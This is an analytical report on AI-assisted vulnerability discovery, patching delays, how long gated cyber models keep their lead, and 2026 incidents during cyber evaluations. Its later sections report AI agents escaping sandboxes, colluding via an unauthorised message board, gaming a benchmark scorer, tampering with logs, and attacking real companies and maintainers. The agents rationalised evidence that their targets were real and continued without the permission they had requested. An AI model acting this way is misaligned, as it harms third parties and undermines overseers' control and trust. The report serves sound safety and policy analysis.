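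Hiring more reviewers would speed up only the first stage, validating findings. Anthropic already has a backlog of confirmed flaws that it has not reported. By November, maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports (71%) and patched 629 of the flaws, so many had evidently read a report but not yet finished a repair. If Anthropic validated findings twice as fast, most of the extra reports would also wait for a patch.

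Trail of Bits similarly found in its own work that AI had made finding bugs the easy part, and that the hard work is confirming them, rating them correctly, writing a patch the maintainer will accept and coordinating disclosure.

### Programmes that help with repairs

OpenAI and Trail of Bits run Patch the Planet, which assigns security engineers to open-source projects and gives them OpenAI's models. The engineers check the findings themselves and supply patches. In the first week, they worked on 19 projects, including curl, Python and the Go programming language. They submitted 64 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and maintainers accepted 37 of them. The engineers also filed 51 public reports of problems, and maintainers closed 19 of those with a fix.

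The 58% of pull requests accepted within a week isn't really comparable to the 12% of Anthropic's reports that have led to patches, because many of the pull requests added tests, tools or features. Trail of Bits says its best contributions were arguably not bug or security fixes. On the other hand, the public count leaves out flaws it reported privately.

In one of those private cases, Trail of Bits reported a group of problems to the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, and the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. Good reports and available maintainers may matter more to the speed of repairs than who writes the patch.

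This work takes a lot of skilled labour. Trail of Bits cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers for the programme. They used GPT-5.5-Cyber to set up a laboratory for fuzzing, a form of testing that feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. The model did this in less than a day, and Trail of Bits estimates that one of its experts would have needed two to three weeks. The company has not published a comparable estimate for the time that AI saves on repairs.

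Lightwell supplies backports, which are fixes rewritten for older versions of a library, to paying customers who still use those versions. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* notes that IBM and Red Hat gave no library names, CVE numbers, severity ratings or time frame for the 400 flaws they say they have fixed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the flaws were dengerous, or whether Anthropic and others had also reported some of them. Red Hat says it passes applicable fixes back to the open-source projects, but users who aren't customers have to wait for the public release.

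Other programmes provide money or credits. Anthropic is giving out its $35 million in credits through the Defender Advantage Fund, starting with a few large pilot grants. Anthropic plans to support three kinds of work:

- patching existing flaws in widely used projects;
- automating scanning and patching in ways that other projects can copy;
- redesigning software so that whole classes of attack no longer work.

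The fund may also pay for finding more flaws, since Infobae reports that it keeps OSS Scanner free for maintainers. Credits spent on drafting and testing patches could shorten the queue, but scanning adds to it. The effect of the $35 million therefore depends heavily on how Anthropic divides it, which the company has not disclosed.

Redesigning software could prevent flaws that nobody has found yet. Most of the CVEs on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors, such as writing past the end of the space set aside for some data. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these automatically. But the benefit varies between projects. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities this year, or 17%.

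Alpha-Omega, which funds security work in open-source projects, can also pay for maintainers' time, because its share of Anthropic's $2.5 million donation is in cash.

| Programme | What it provides | Published results | Cost | What outsiders can't check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the Planet | Engineers, models and patches | First week: 37 of 64 pull requests accepted, 19 of 51 reported problems fixed | Dozens of engineers; no budget published | Private reports, and whether the pace lasted |
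| Lightwell | Fixes for old versions of Java libraries | More than 400 flaws fixed | Customers pay; no total published | Which libraries, how severe the flaws were, and how long the work took |
| Alpha-Omega | Grants | No count of fixes tied to Anthropic's donation | Share of $2.5 million in cash | How many repairs the money paid for |
| Defender Advantage Fund | Claude credits | None at launch | $35 million in credits | How much goes to repairs and how much to scanning |

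Patch the Planet has the best evidence of the four, because anyone can read the accepted changes. It is also the hardest to expand. Over 30 projects had joined when Trail of Bits described the first week, whereas Anthropic had reported flaws to 680 projects by November, and no company has enough experienced engineers to help all of them this way.

### Installing the fixes

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, but warns that this doesn't mean many people have installed it. None of the four programmes has published how many systems run the repaired versions.

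It would be hard for anyone to find out whether fixes to a library like libcurl have been installed. Stenberg estimates that libcurl has thirty billion installations, including in cars, fridges, ovens and medical devices. Most of the companies that use it never tell the project, so the maintainers can't remind them to update. curl released the fix for its serious memory flaw on 14 October, but a car maker that uses libcurl still has to notice the release, build the new version into its own software, test it and send it to the cars.

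Once a fix is public, attackers can study it. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' Impact on N-day Exploits* (June 2026) evaluates how far language models can speed up and automate attacks on publicly known flaws that some owners have not patched. The company attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to such flaws. AI makes the problem worse if it shortens the time needed to turn a patch into an exploit, since owners don't automatically install patches faster.

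Other evidence from 2026 suggests that users already have little time to install a fix before attackers can exploit the flaw. A reliable exploit for Copy Fail was public within a day of the flaw's announcement, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's test of building exploits from known flaws. Stenberg says that whenever curl announces new CVEs, "an army of AI-using researchers" feeds the fixes to models to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the repair. Those researchers report what they find, but an attacker could run the same search and keep the results secret.

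Owners of affected systems take much longer. Moody's, the credit rating company, found that organisations typically take three months to patch exploited vulnerabilities, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. Owners have the most reason to patch these quickly, so other flaws may take even longer. The NCSC's deputy technology chief wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours.

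Three months is also twice the 45 days that Anthropic normally gives users to install a patch before it publishes the full details. Suppose that every 90 days, half of the owners who are still unpatched install the patch. About 71% would then still be exposed after 45 days, and about 6% after a year. Waiting longer to publish would help the majority who patch slowly only if attackers couldn't learn enough from the patch itself to exploit the flaw, and models that read patches well make it more likely that they can.

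Installing patches sooner may prevent more attacks than writing them sooner by the same number of days, because any attacker can learn about a flaw from its released patch. But installation can't start until a patch exists, so maintainers first need time to fix the thousands of flaws that still have no patch.

Some software largely avoids the delay. Browsers such as Firefox install updates automatically, and large cloud companies can patch their own machines. Glasswing partners' fixes to their own products may therefore have protected people sooner than many of the open-source fixes did.

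Lightwell's backports could speed up patching old software, since a bank can fix a flaw without upgrading first. They also arrive through the tools that customers already use to build and test their software. They seem like a good way to shorten the three months, at least for companies that can pay. IBM and Red Hat haven't published how soon customers install the fixes, so outsiders can't tell how much time the backports save.

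## How long the defenders' head start lasts

Early access to a model protects a system only if its owner installs the fix before attackers can find the same flaw. For a flaw that only the gated model can find at first, the condition is:

*F* + *T* + *P* + *I* < *H*

*F* is the number of days defenders take to find the flaw after they get the model. *T* is the time they spend on triage, *P* is the time the maintainer takes to write and release a patch, and *I* is the time the owner takes to install it. *H* is the head start. The table uses illustrative numbers and a head start of 120 days.

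| | Find | Triage | Patch | Install | Total | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 136 | No |
| Find the flaw in an hour | 0.04 | 30 | 45 | 60 | About 135 | No |
| Triage in 10 days | 1 | 10 | 45 | 60 | 116 | Yes |

Finding the flaw faster changes almost nothing here because finding it was already quick. Speed matters more for a flaw that defenders reach late. If they don't search a program until day 50, only 70 days remain for everything else.

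Owners also install patches at different speeds, so a fix can reach some of them too late. Suppose that every 90 days, half of the owners who are still unpatched install the fix. With 30 days of triage, the patch comes out on day 76, and about 29% of owners have installed it by day 120. Cutting triage to 10 days moves the release to day 56 and raises that share to about 39%.

The condition is also too generous, because attackers who can read a patch don't need to find the flaw themselves. *Open-weight models*, a page from the research institute Epoch AI, describes an October test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai). The model built working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, Mythos Preview built eight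 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. It also built eight from 21 Windows kernel patches without access to the source code.

Defenders have to find, triage and patch a flaw before their head start ends, and owners then have to install the fix before attackers turn it into an exploit. In the Firefox test, attackers could have started work on an exploit before users had anything to install.

### When other closed models caught up

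Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, though many partners had already been using it for several weeks. On 23 April, 16 days after the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) uses these results to argue that restricting one model gains little time.

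That measure probably used a weaker model than the partners had. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that some early comparisons used an internal version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of writing exploits, into a single index. On this index, the version that partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The difference is about four months of normal progress, but it is uncertain because the intervals overlap.

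By August, other closed models had caught up on at least one test. In an assessment updated on the 12th, NIST counted four publicly released closed models that had finished AISI's 32-step network attack, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. The newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in six.

The release of an equally good closed model doesn't end the defenders' head start if its safeguards hold, because ordinary users can't switch them off as the testers did. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 went on general sale without causing a cyber catastrophe. Its safeguards may have stopped attackers, or attackers may have lacked something else they needed. Either way, the date when anyone can download a comparable model matters more than the date when a closed one goes on sale, because a developer can't withdraw a downloaded model or monitor its users.

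### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI published its first public estimate of the open-weight gap on 17 July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from problems that a data analyst might solve to ones that require an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. The upper figure comes from the simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few networks to test on. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did little to get the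 best performance out of them.

All of these comparisons were with closed models that predate Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jump.

Other measurements use different tasks but give similar gaps:

- Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, estimated 5.7 months in April, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It used 291 tasks and measured difficulty by how long the work takes human experts.
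- Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in May, but on general ability, not cybersecurity.
- In October, Barry, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, placed GLM-5.3 where the best closed models had been six to seven months before on Epoch AI's cyber index.

These figures measure how long ago a closed model was as good as today's best open one, not how long the open model will take to catch up. Epoch AI's four-month gap was also eight points on its general index, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

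Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says private tests might overstate the gap, because some testers run open models through outside hosting companies that may degrade them.

### Has an open model matched Mythos Preview?

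CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 and found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out. Uren (2026) was therefore premature in arguing in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight models had already closed the gap.

A stronger candidate, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, arrived in July. It finished AISI's 32-step attack once in ten attempts, so an attacker who tried it on ten networks as weak as AISI's might expect to take over one. But it was much worse at writing exploits. NIST reported its results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program they choose. The best closed models achieved it for 20 of the flaws on average.

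On 29 September, Anthropic said that comparable models "have now arrived". *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but failed against Claude's. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and has a stake in the claim that dangerous models need safeguards.

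Other evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview but not level with it. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 in mid-September, and six to seven months earlier was February or March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular also ran GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, and that the model completed three at least once. Even if GLM-5.3 had completed those three every time, its average would be 23%. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs on Irregular's suite, so Mythos Preview was ahead if the scenarios were the same.

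Irregular found another reason for caution when it tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had used code it remembered from training. The remembered code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only confirmed what it had already found. An attacker can benefit from this memory too, but a model that relies on it may do worse on private software. Irregular has also seen closed models use remembered code.

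The gap looks smaller for attacks on simulated networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report based on WIRED's, describes a November test in which the company Vals compared models on two simulated corporate networks. GPT-6 Sol with Daybreak access met about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%. On the harder network, GPT-6 Sol scored 27 out of 31 and DeepSeek scored 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, so an attacker could afford many more attempts with DeepSeek. OpenAI had a stronger model than GPT-6 Sol, so the gap between DeepSeek and the frontier was probably wider.

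| Possible end of the head start | Days after 7 April | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, 23 April | 16 | Its safeguards limit attackers, and partners probably had a stronger model |
| Moonshot's target for publishing Kimi K3's weights, 27 July | 111 | It could attack weak networks but failed to complete exploits |
| CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3, 17 September | 163 | It was probably still slightly behind Mythos Preview |
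| Mythos Preview's announcement plus Epoch AI's gap of six to seven months, 7 October to 7 November | 183 to 214 | This is an extrapolation, not a test |

A reasonable estimate of the head start is therefore around five or six months for finding flaws and writing exploits, and less for attacking weak networks. That is too short for much open-source software. If an owner takes three months to install a patch, as organisations typically do even for exploited flaws, a head start of 163 days leaves 73 days to find and triage the flaw and write the patch. At least about half of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May were still unpatched on 2 November, 209 days after the announcement.

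Developers of open-weight models can also give defenders some time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. Defenders can find flaws in two weeks, but they can rarely repair them that quickly.

### Reproducing the showcased findings

If older or smaller models can find the same flaws as Mythos Preview, defenders never had much of a head start. Several people have tested this, but not all of them gave the models the same task.

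The security startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is much easier than finding it, because a model given the right few lines of code, and a hint that something may be wrong with them, skips most of the search.

*Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog *I've done some things*, tested AI models on nine flaws that Mythos Preview had found, using the code as it was before the fixes. Its author suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated. Several models could identify every flaw when told where to look and what to look for. When given only the name of the affected file, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Xiaomi's MiMo and Google's open-weight Gemma 4 each found four of the nine.

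The test was small and flawed. Most models had one attempt at each bug, but Gemma had more because its server kept crashing. The models could also have looked up the answers online, though the author saw no sign that they did. The results were worse than the author expected and gave "some credence" to the claim that Mythos is unusually good at this.

Telling a model which file contains the flaw is still a hint. The paper argues otherwise because auditors routinely check every file in a project, but an attacker who does this with a large program also gets every false alarm. If a model wrongly flagged 1% of 10,000 safe files, someone would have to check 100 false reports to find the few real flaws.

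*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* reports an even sharper contrast, with its system finding all nine flaws when assisted and none when working autonomously. The assistance took months to design and included knowledge of common kinds of flaw and a tool that detects memory errors. Supporters of gating can argue that a typical attacker couldn't build this. The paper responds that governments worry most about states and organised criminals, who could, and that anyone can copy such a system once someone publishes it.

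Partners' results don't show how much the model contributed. Epoch AI counted publicly catalogued high- and critical-severity flaws from 21 notable organisations, and found 142% more in April than the 2025 baseline and 262% more in May. But Anthropic's credits also paid for more searching, which may explain part of the rise. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws may lie mainly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Epoch AI based its conclusion about finding flaws partly on Mythos Preview's first scan of curl, which probably missed most of the flaws there.

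A social media post reproduced by Mediafax describes a paper that compared 13 companies in Glasswing with 267 Chinese technology companies, which couldn't join. The Glasswing companies disclosed about 120% more flaws than the Chinese companies, but only about 40% more than 26 large companies outside China. Anthropic chose the members, so even the smaller difference may partly reflect how seriously those companies already took security.

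### Leaks and copying

An attacker who steals a gated model's parameters, or weights, doesn't have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, but cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Its finding on thefts predates Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview by four months, so it doesn't cover the gated cyber models of 2026. Unauthorised use through a partner's account would be hard for outsiders to detect, since the developer and the partner would usually learn of it first and might prefer not to disclose it.

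A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on the original's answers, a method known as distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised this as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weak exploit results. Safeguards withhold most answers about exploits, so a model trained this way could become good at programming without becoming equally good at attacks. Kimi K3's results are consistent with distillation but don't establish it, because Moonshot may simply have trained the model less on security.

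If the explanation is right, gated access slows competitors as well as criminals. It would also give competitors a reason to seek approval as defenders, because approved users can get answers that ordinary users can't.

### What attackers have done with AI

When releases are five months apart, attacks may begin sooner or later than that gap suggests. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes between the gap in release dates, the time a particular attacker needs to get a good enough substitute, and actual attacks. A state may train its own model or steal one before any public release, while a criminal may need months to learn how to use a model that anyone can download.

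Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence of how attackers use AI in practice. The company studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched what their users did to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

Most of the users, 560 (67.3%), had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, or moving from one machine to others inside a network. But Anthropic rated 56% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the second half of the period, up from 33% in the first. Attackers' use of AI also shifted away from phishing and toward work inside networks they had already entered.

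The least skilled users averaged about 16 different techniques and the most skilled about 20, a smaller gap than one might expect. AI may therefore already be easing the shortage of skilled intruders that could explain why Log4Shell did so little damage.

The most dangerous users had built systems that let the model carry out successive stages of an attack with little supervision. In an espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, a state-sponsored group used Claude Code this way against targets around the world. The group used 30 techniques, about as many as some medium-risk users, but Anthropic gave it the maximum risk score.

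The study shows that attackers were already getting useful help before gated cyber models existed. It can't show whether gating works, because the study period ended before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It covers only Claude users whom Anthropic caught, and only cases with enough detail to analyse, so it leaves out criminals who used open-weight models instead. The rise in risk could reflect better models, more experienced attackers or changes in what Anthropic detected.

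Criminals have taken an interest in open models. A security consultant said in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2 for hacking. These discussions don't show how many attacks followed.

The October disclosure of php2shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, was a better test of what attackers could do. PHP runs roughly 69% of websites whose server language is known. A researcher with Daybreak access found the flaws using GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Hacktron's *php2shell*, many people scanned for vulnerable servers and some attacks on decoy servers succeeded, but by late October there was no convincing public evidence of large-scale attacks.

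Hacktron, a security company, suggests that attackers had trouble adapting the exploit to each target. It gave five models a working exploit and asked them to adapt it to a realistic installation of MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. GLM-5.3 ran code on its own local copy but hadn't broken into the remote target after more than 20 hours. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash didn't get past the first step.

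This is some of the best evidence that gating delays attacks, but it comes from one company's test of one task. It also seems to conflict with GLM-5.3's success in turning Firefox fixes into exploits. The model may be good enough for some targets and not others, or Epoch AI may have given it more help. Hacktron offers another explanation for the lack of attacks, which is that stolen data is hard to sell and criminals risk prison. If so, a better open model might not increase attacks by much.

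### What would settle the question

Researchers would need to test every major open-weight model when its weights come out, on the tasks that Mythos Preview completed in April. They should score three skills separately: finding flaws unaided in a large program, writing exploits, and attacking a whole network. The flaw-finding tests should use code that the models can't have memorised.

They would also need to know how many serious flaws defenders had closed by each of those dates, with maintainers judging which flaws are serious. A released patch shouldn't count as full protection. If maintainers had patched 70 of 100 serious flaws and half of the affected systems had installed each patch, the head start would have removed only about 35% of the exposure, assuming each flaw affects the same number of systems.

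Anthropic could run part of this test now. It knows of thousands of software flaws that it hasn't made public, so no model can have learned about them from its disclosures. It could give each new open-weight model the affected programs, without saying where the flaws are, and publish the share of the flaws that the model finds.

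## Whether dangerous capabilities can be tested without harm

To find out whether a new model matches Mythos Preview, testers have to let it attack something. A realistic test needs a capable model, hacking tools, a network and reduced safeguards, since testers can't measure what a model can do if it refuses their requests. A real attack needs much the same things, so testers run the model in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems. If the isolation fails, the model may attack someone who never agreed to take part.

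In 2026, models attacked outsiders during tests by or for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and AISI. Cutting every test off from the internet would have prevented most of these cases. But *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) points out that real attackers have internet access, so a test without it may not represent a realistic risk. A developer might then release a model with weak safeguards because the model did badly in an unrealistic test.

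### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, which measures whether AI agents can turn 898 real software flaws into working exploits, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), a Greek report. OpenAI had tried to isolate the models from the internet, but they used a previously unknown flaw to get out, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and later Hugging Face's. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

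Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Each agent had its own sandbox, but this had not isolated the agents from each other.

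Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood researcher, wrote in a post that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole benchmark. They then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. METR thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. If so, the agents harmed another company as a side effect of trying to get a good score.

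OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But CyberScoop noted that OpenAI's own report traced the behaviour back to May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had failed to act on several warnings. The investigation therefore covers the attack but not the weeks in which OpenAI could have prevented it. A commenter on the forum LessWrong called the investigation's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

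### One evaluator, several companies

OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six test runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. All six involved test environments run by Irregular, the security company that later assessed GPT-6 Astra.

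The models' task was to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's prompt told them they had no internet access. They did have it, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The consequences differed:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
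- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
- An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. In a letter to the company, Rep. Casar's office (2026) noted that the earliest case had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after each evaluation. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs involved.

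The July search missed a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. Anthropic discovered it in August, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Other companies had used the same evaluator, Irregular. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told the company on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Meta then confirmed a similar breach by its Muse Spark model. On 18 September, after a question from the Wall Street Journal, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had reached three companies in May and stopped each time. Tech Trenches' blog post *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies* counts Google as the fourth developer affected through Irregular.

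EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) says that Irregular was not involved in the Hugging Face breach, or in a test where Kimi K3 got around its restrictions and copied answers from the internet.

| Test | Who ran the environment | Did the testers intend internet access? | Outsiders affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | OpenAI | No | Hugging Face and accounts on other services |
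| Anthropic's four cases | Irregular | No | Three organisations in the first three cases, and others in the fourth |
| OpenAI's outside test | Irregular | No | One website |
| Meta's test | Irregular | No | One company |
| Google's test | Irregular, according to Tech Trenches | Unclear | Three companies |
| Kimi K3's test | Frontier Security, with AISI's software | No | No breach reported |
| AISI's July runs | AISI | Yes | Real people and an open-source project; the most serious attempts failed |

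Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the incidents its customers disclosed to a single test scenario. But Anthropic says its first three incidents each occurred in a different scenario, so one scenario can't explain them all. The shared name explains why several models attacked the same website, but the open internet connection was the wider problem. Irregular wrote before Google confirmed its own case, so its account doesn't establish whether that case had the same cause.

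When companies share one evaluator, their models are easier to compare, but one mistake can affect them all. Separate contracts and reviews don't help much if every company's model runs on the same badly configured system. But a shared evaluator can pass on a warning quickly. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and OpenAI heard about its own case two days later.

SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes requiring evaluators that discover a faulty set-up to tell past customers whether their tests used it. Evaluators would need to record the configuration of every run, and these records would also help investigators.

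### AISI's runs on the live internet

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in total. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

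Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs influenced each other, which makes the comparison less clear. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another company's agent had left in public. Anyone who tests several companies' models at once therefore also needs to stop them from using what the others leave on public websites.

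AISI gives several reasons for what happened. Some prompts wrongly led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution, although agents also misbehaved when they had the right instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with weaker models and did not reconsider this quickly enough. Willison (2026) criticised AISI for running the agents without restricting their network access.

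AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. The unsanctioned activity had started three days earlier. Monitoring built for the test itself might have caught it sooner.

### Were the models at fault?

In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and the company largely took this at face value.

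Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that reading in September. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its run and given it clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it carry on, and had pursued the task recklessly.

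Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Clear instructions might therefore have prevented the Opus case, but they would protect less well against a model that explains away what it sees. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

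Anthropic also built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 test. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate the danger. But it is hard to build a test that models can't distinguish from reality, and testing on real systems could hurt someone.

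### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of vetting users

AISI tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. In September it reported that the model had made unrequested attacks on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that Astra sometimes asked for permission and then continued without getting it.

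Astra's system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, claims that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* likewise reports fewer unauthorised or destructive actions in simulated browsing and office work. These results don't refute AISI's, because both companies' models may behave well in office work and badly when told to attack a network. A stronger model can also complete attacks that a weaker one tries but fails to complete, so part of the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% may reflect skill rather than a greater willingness to break rules.

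Access programmes have the same weakness as these tests, because an identity check doesn't stop a model from launching attacks outside an honest user's task. AISI and Irregular are the sort of users that developers want to approve, and neither intended to attack anyone. If Astra's 29.2% rate applied to an approved customer's work and each run were independent, ten runs would have a 97% chance of including at least one such attack. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, the chance would be 48%. Real work may produce far lower rates than AISI's scenario did, but a company that runs thousands of tasks would need very low rates to avoid these attacks.

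Customers who get relaxed safeguards also lose some protection against this. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. A monitor given the limits of a job could restore some of that protection by allowing an authorised attack on a client's server and blocking attacks on anyone else's.

Anthropic's top two access tiers already require controls on outbound network traffic. These are easy to set in a laboratory, but a penetration tester has to reach the client's live systems, so a mistake in the list of permitted addresses could still expose a third party's systems. Since the incidents, Anthropic has been writing further practices for partners who use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards.

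### Pauses and new rules

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. Internal ones resumed after a brief pause, and external ones had resumed by 31 August under new conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the practices it asked every outside organisation to commit to before testing unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- Run tests in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation. Anthropic will consider exceptions if the testers can reliably detect and stop actions outside the task.
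- Have the model try to escape beforehand, offline and under close human supervision.
- Check that the task has a solution, since agents facing an impossible one are more likely to look elsewhere.
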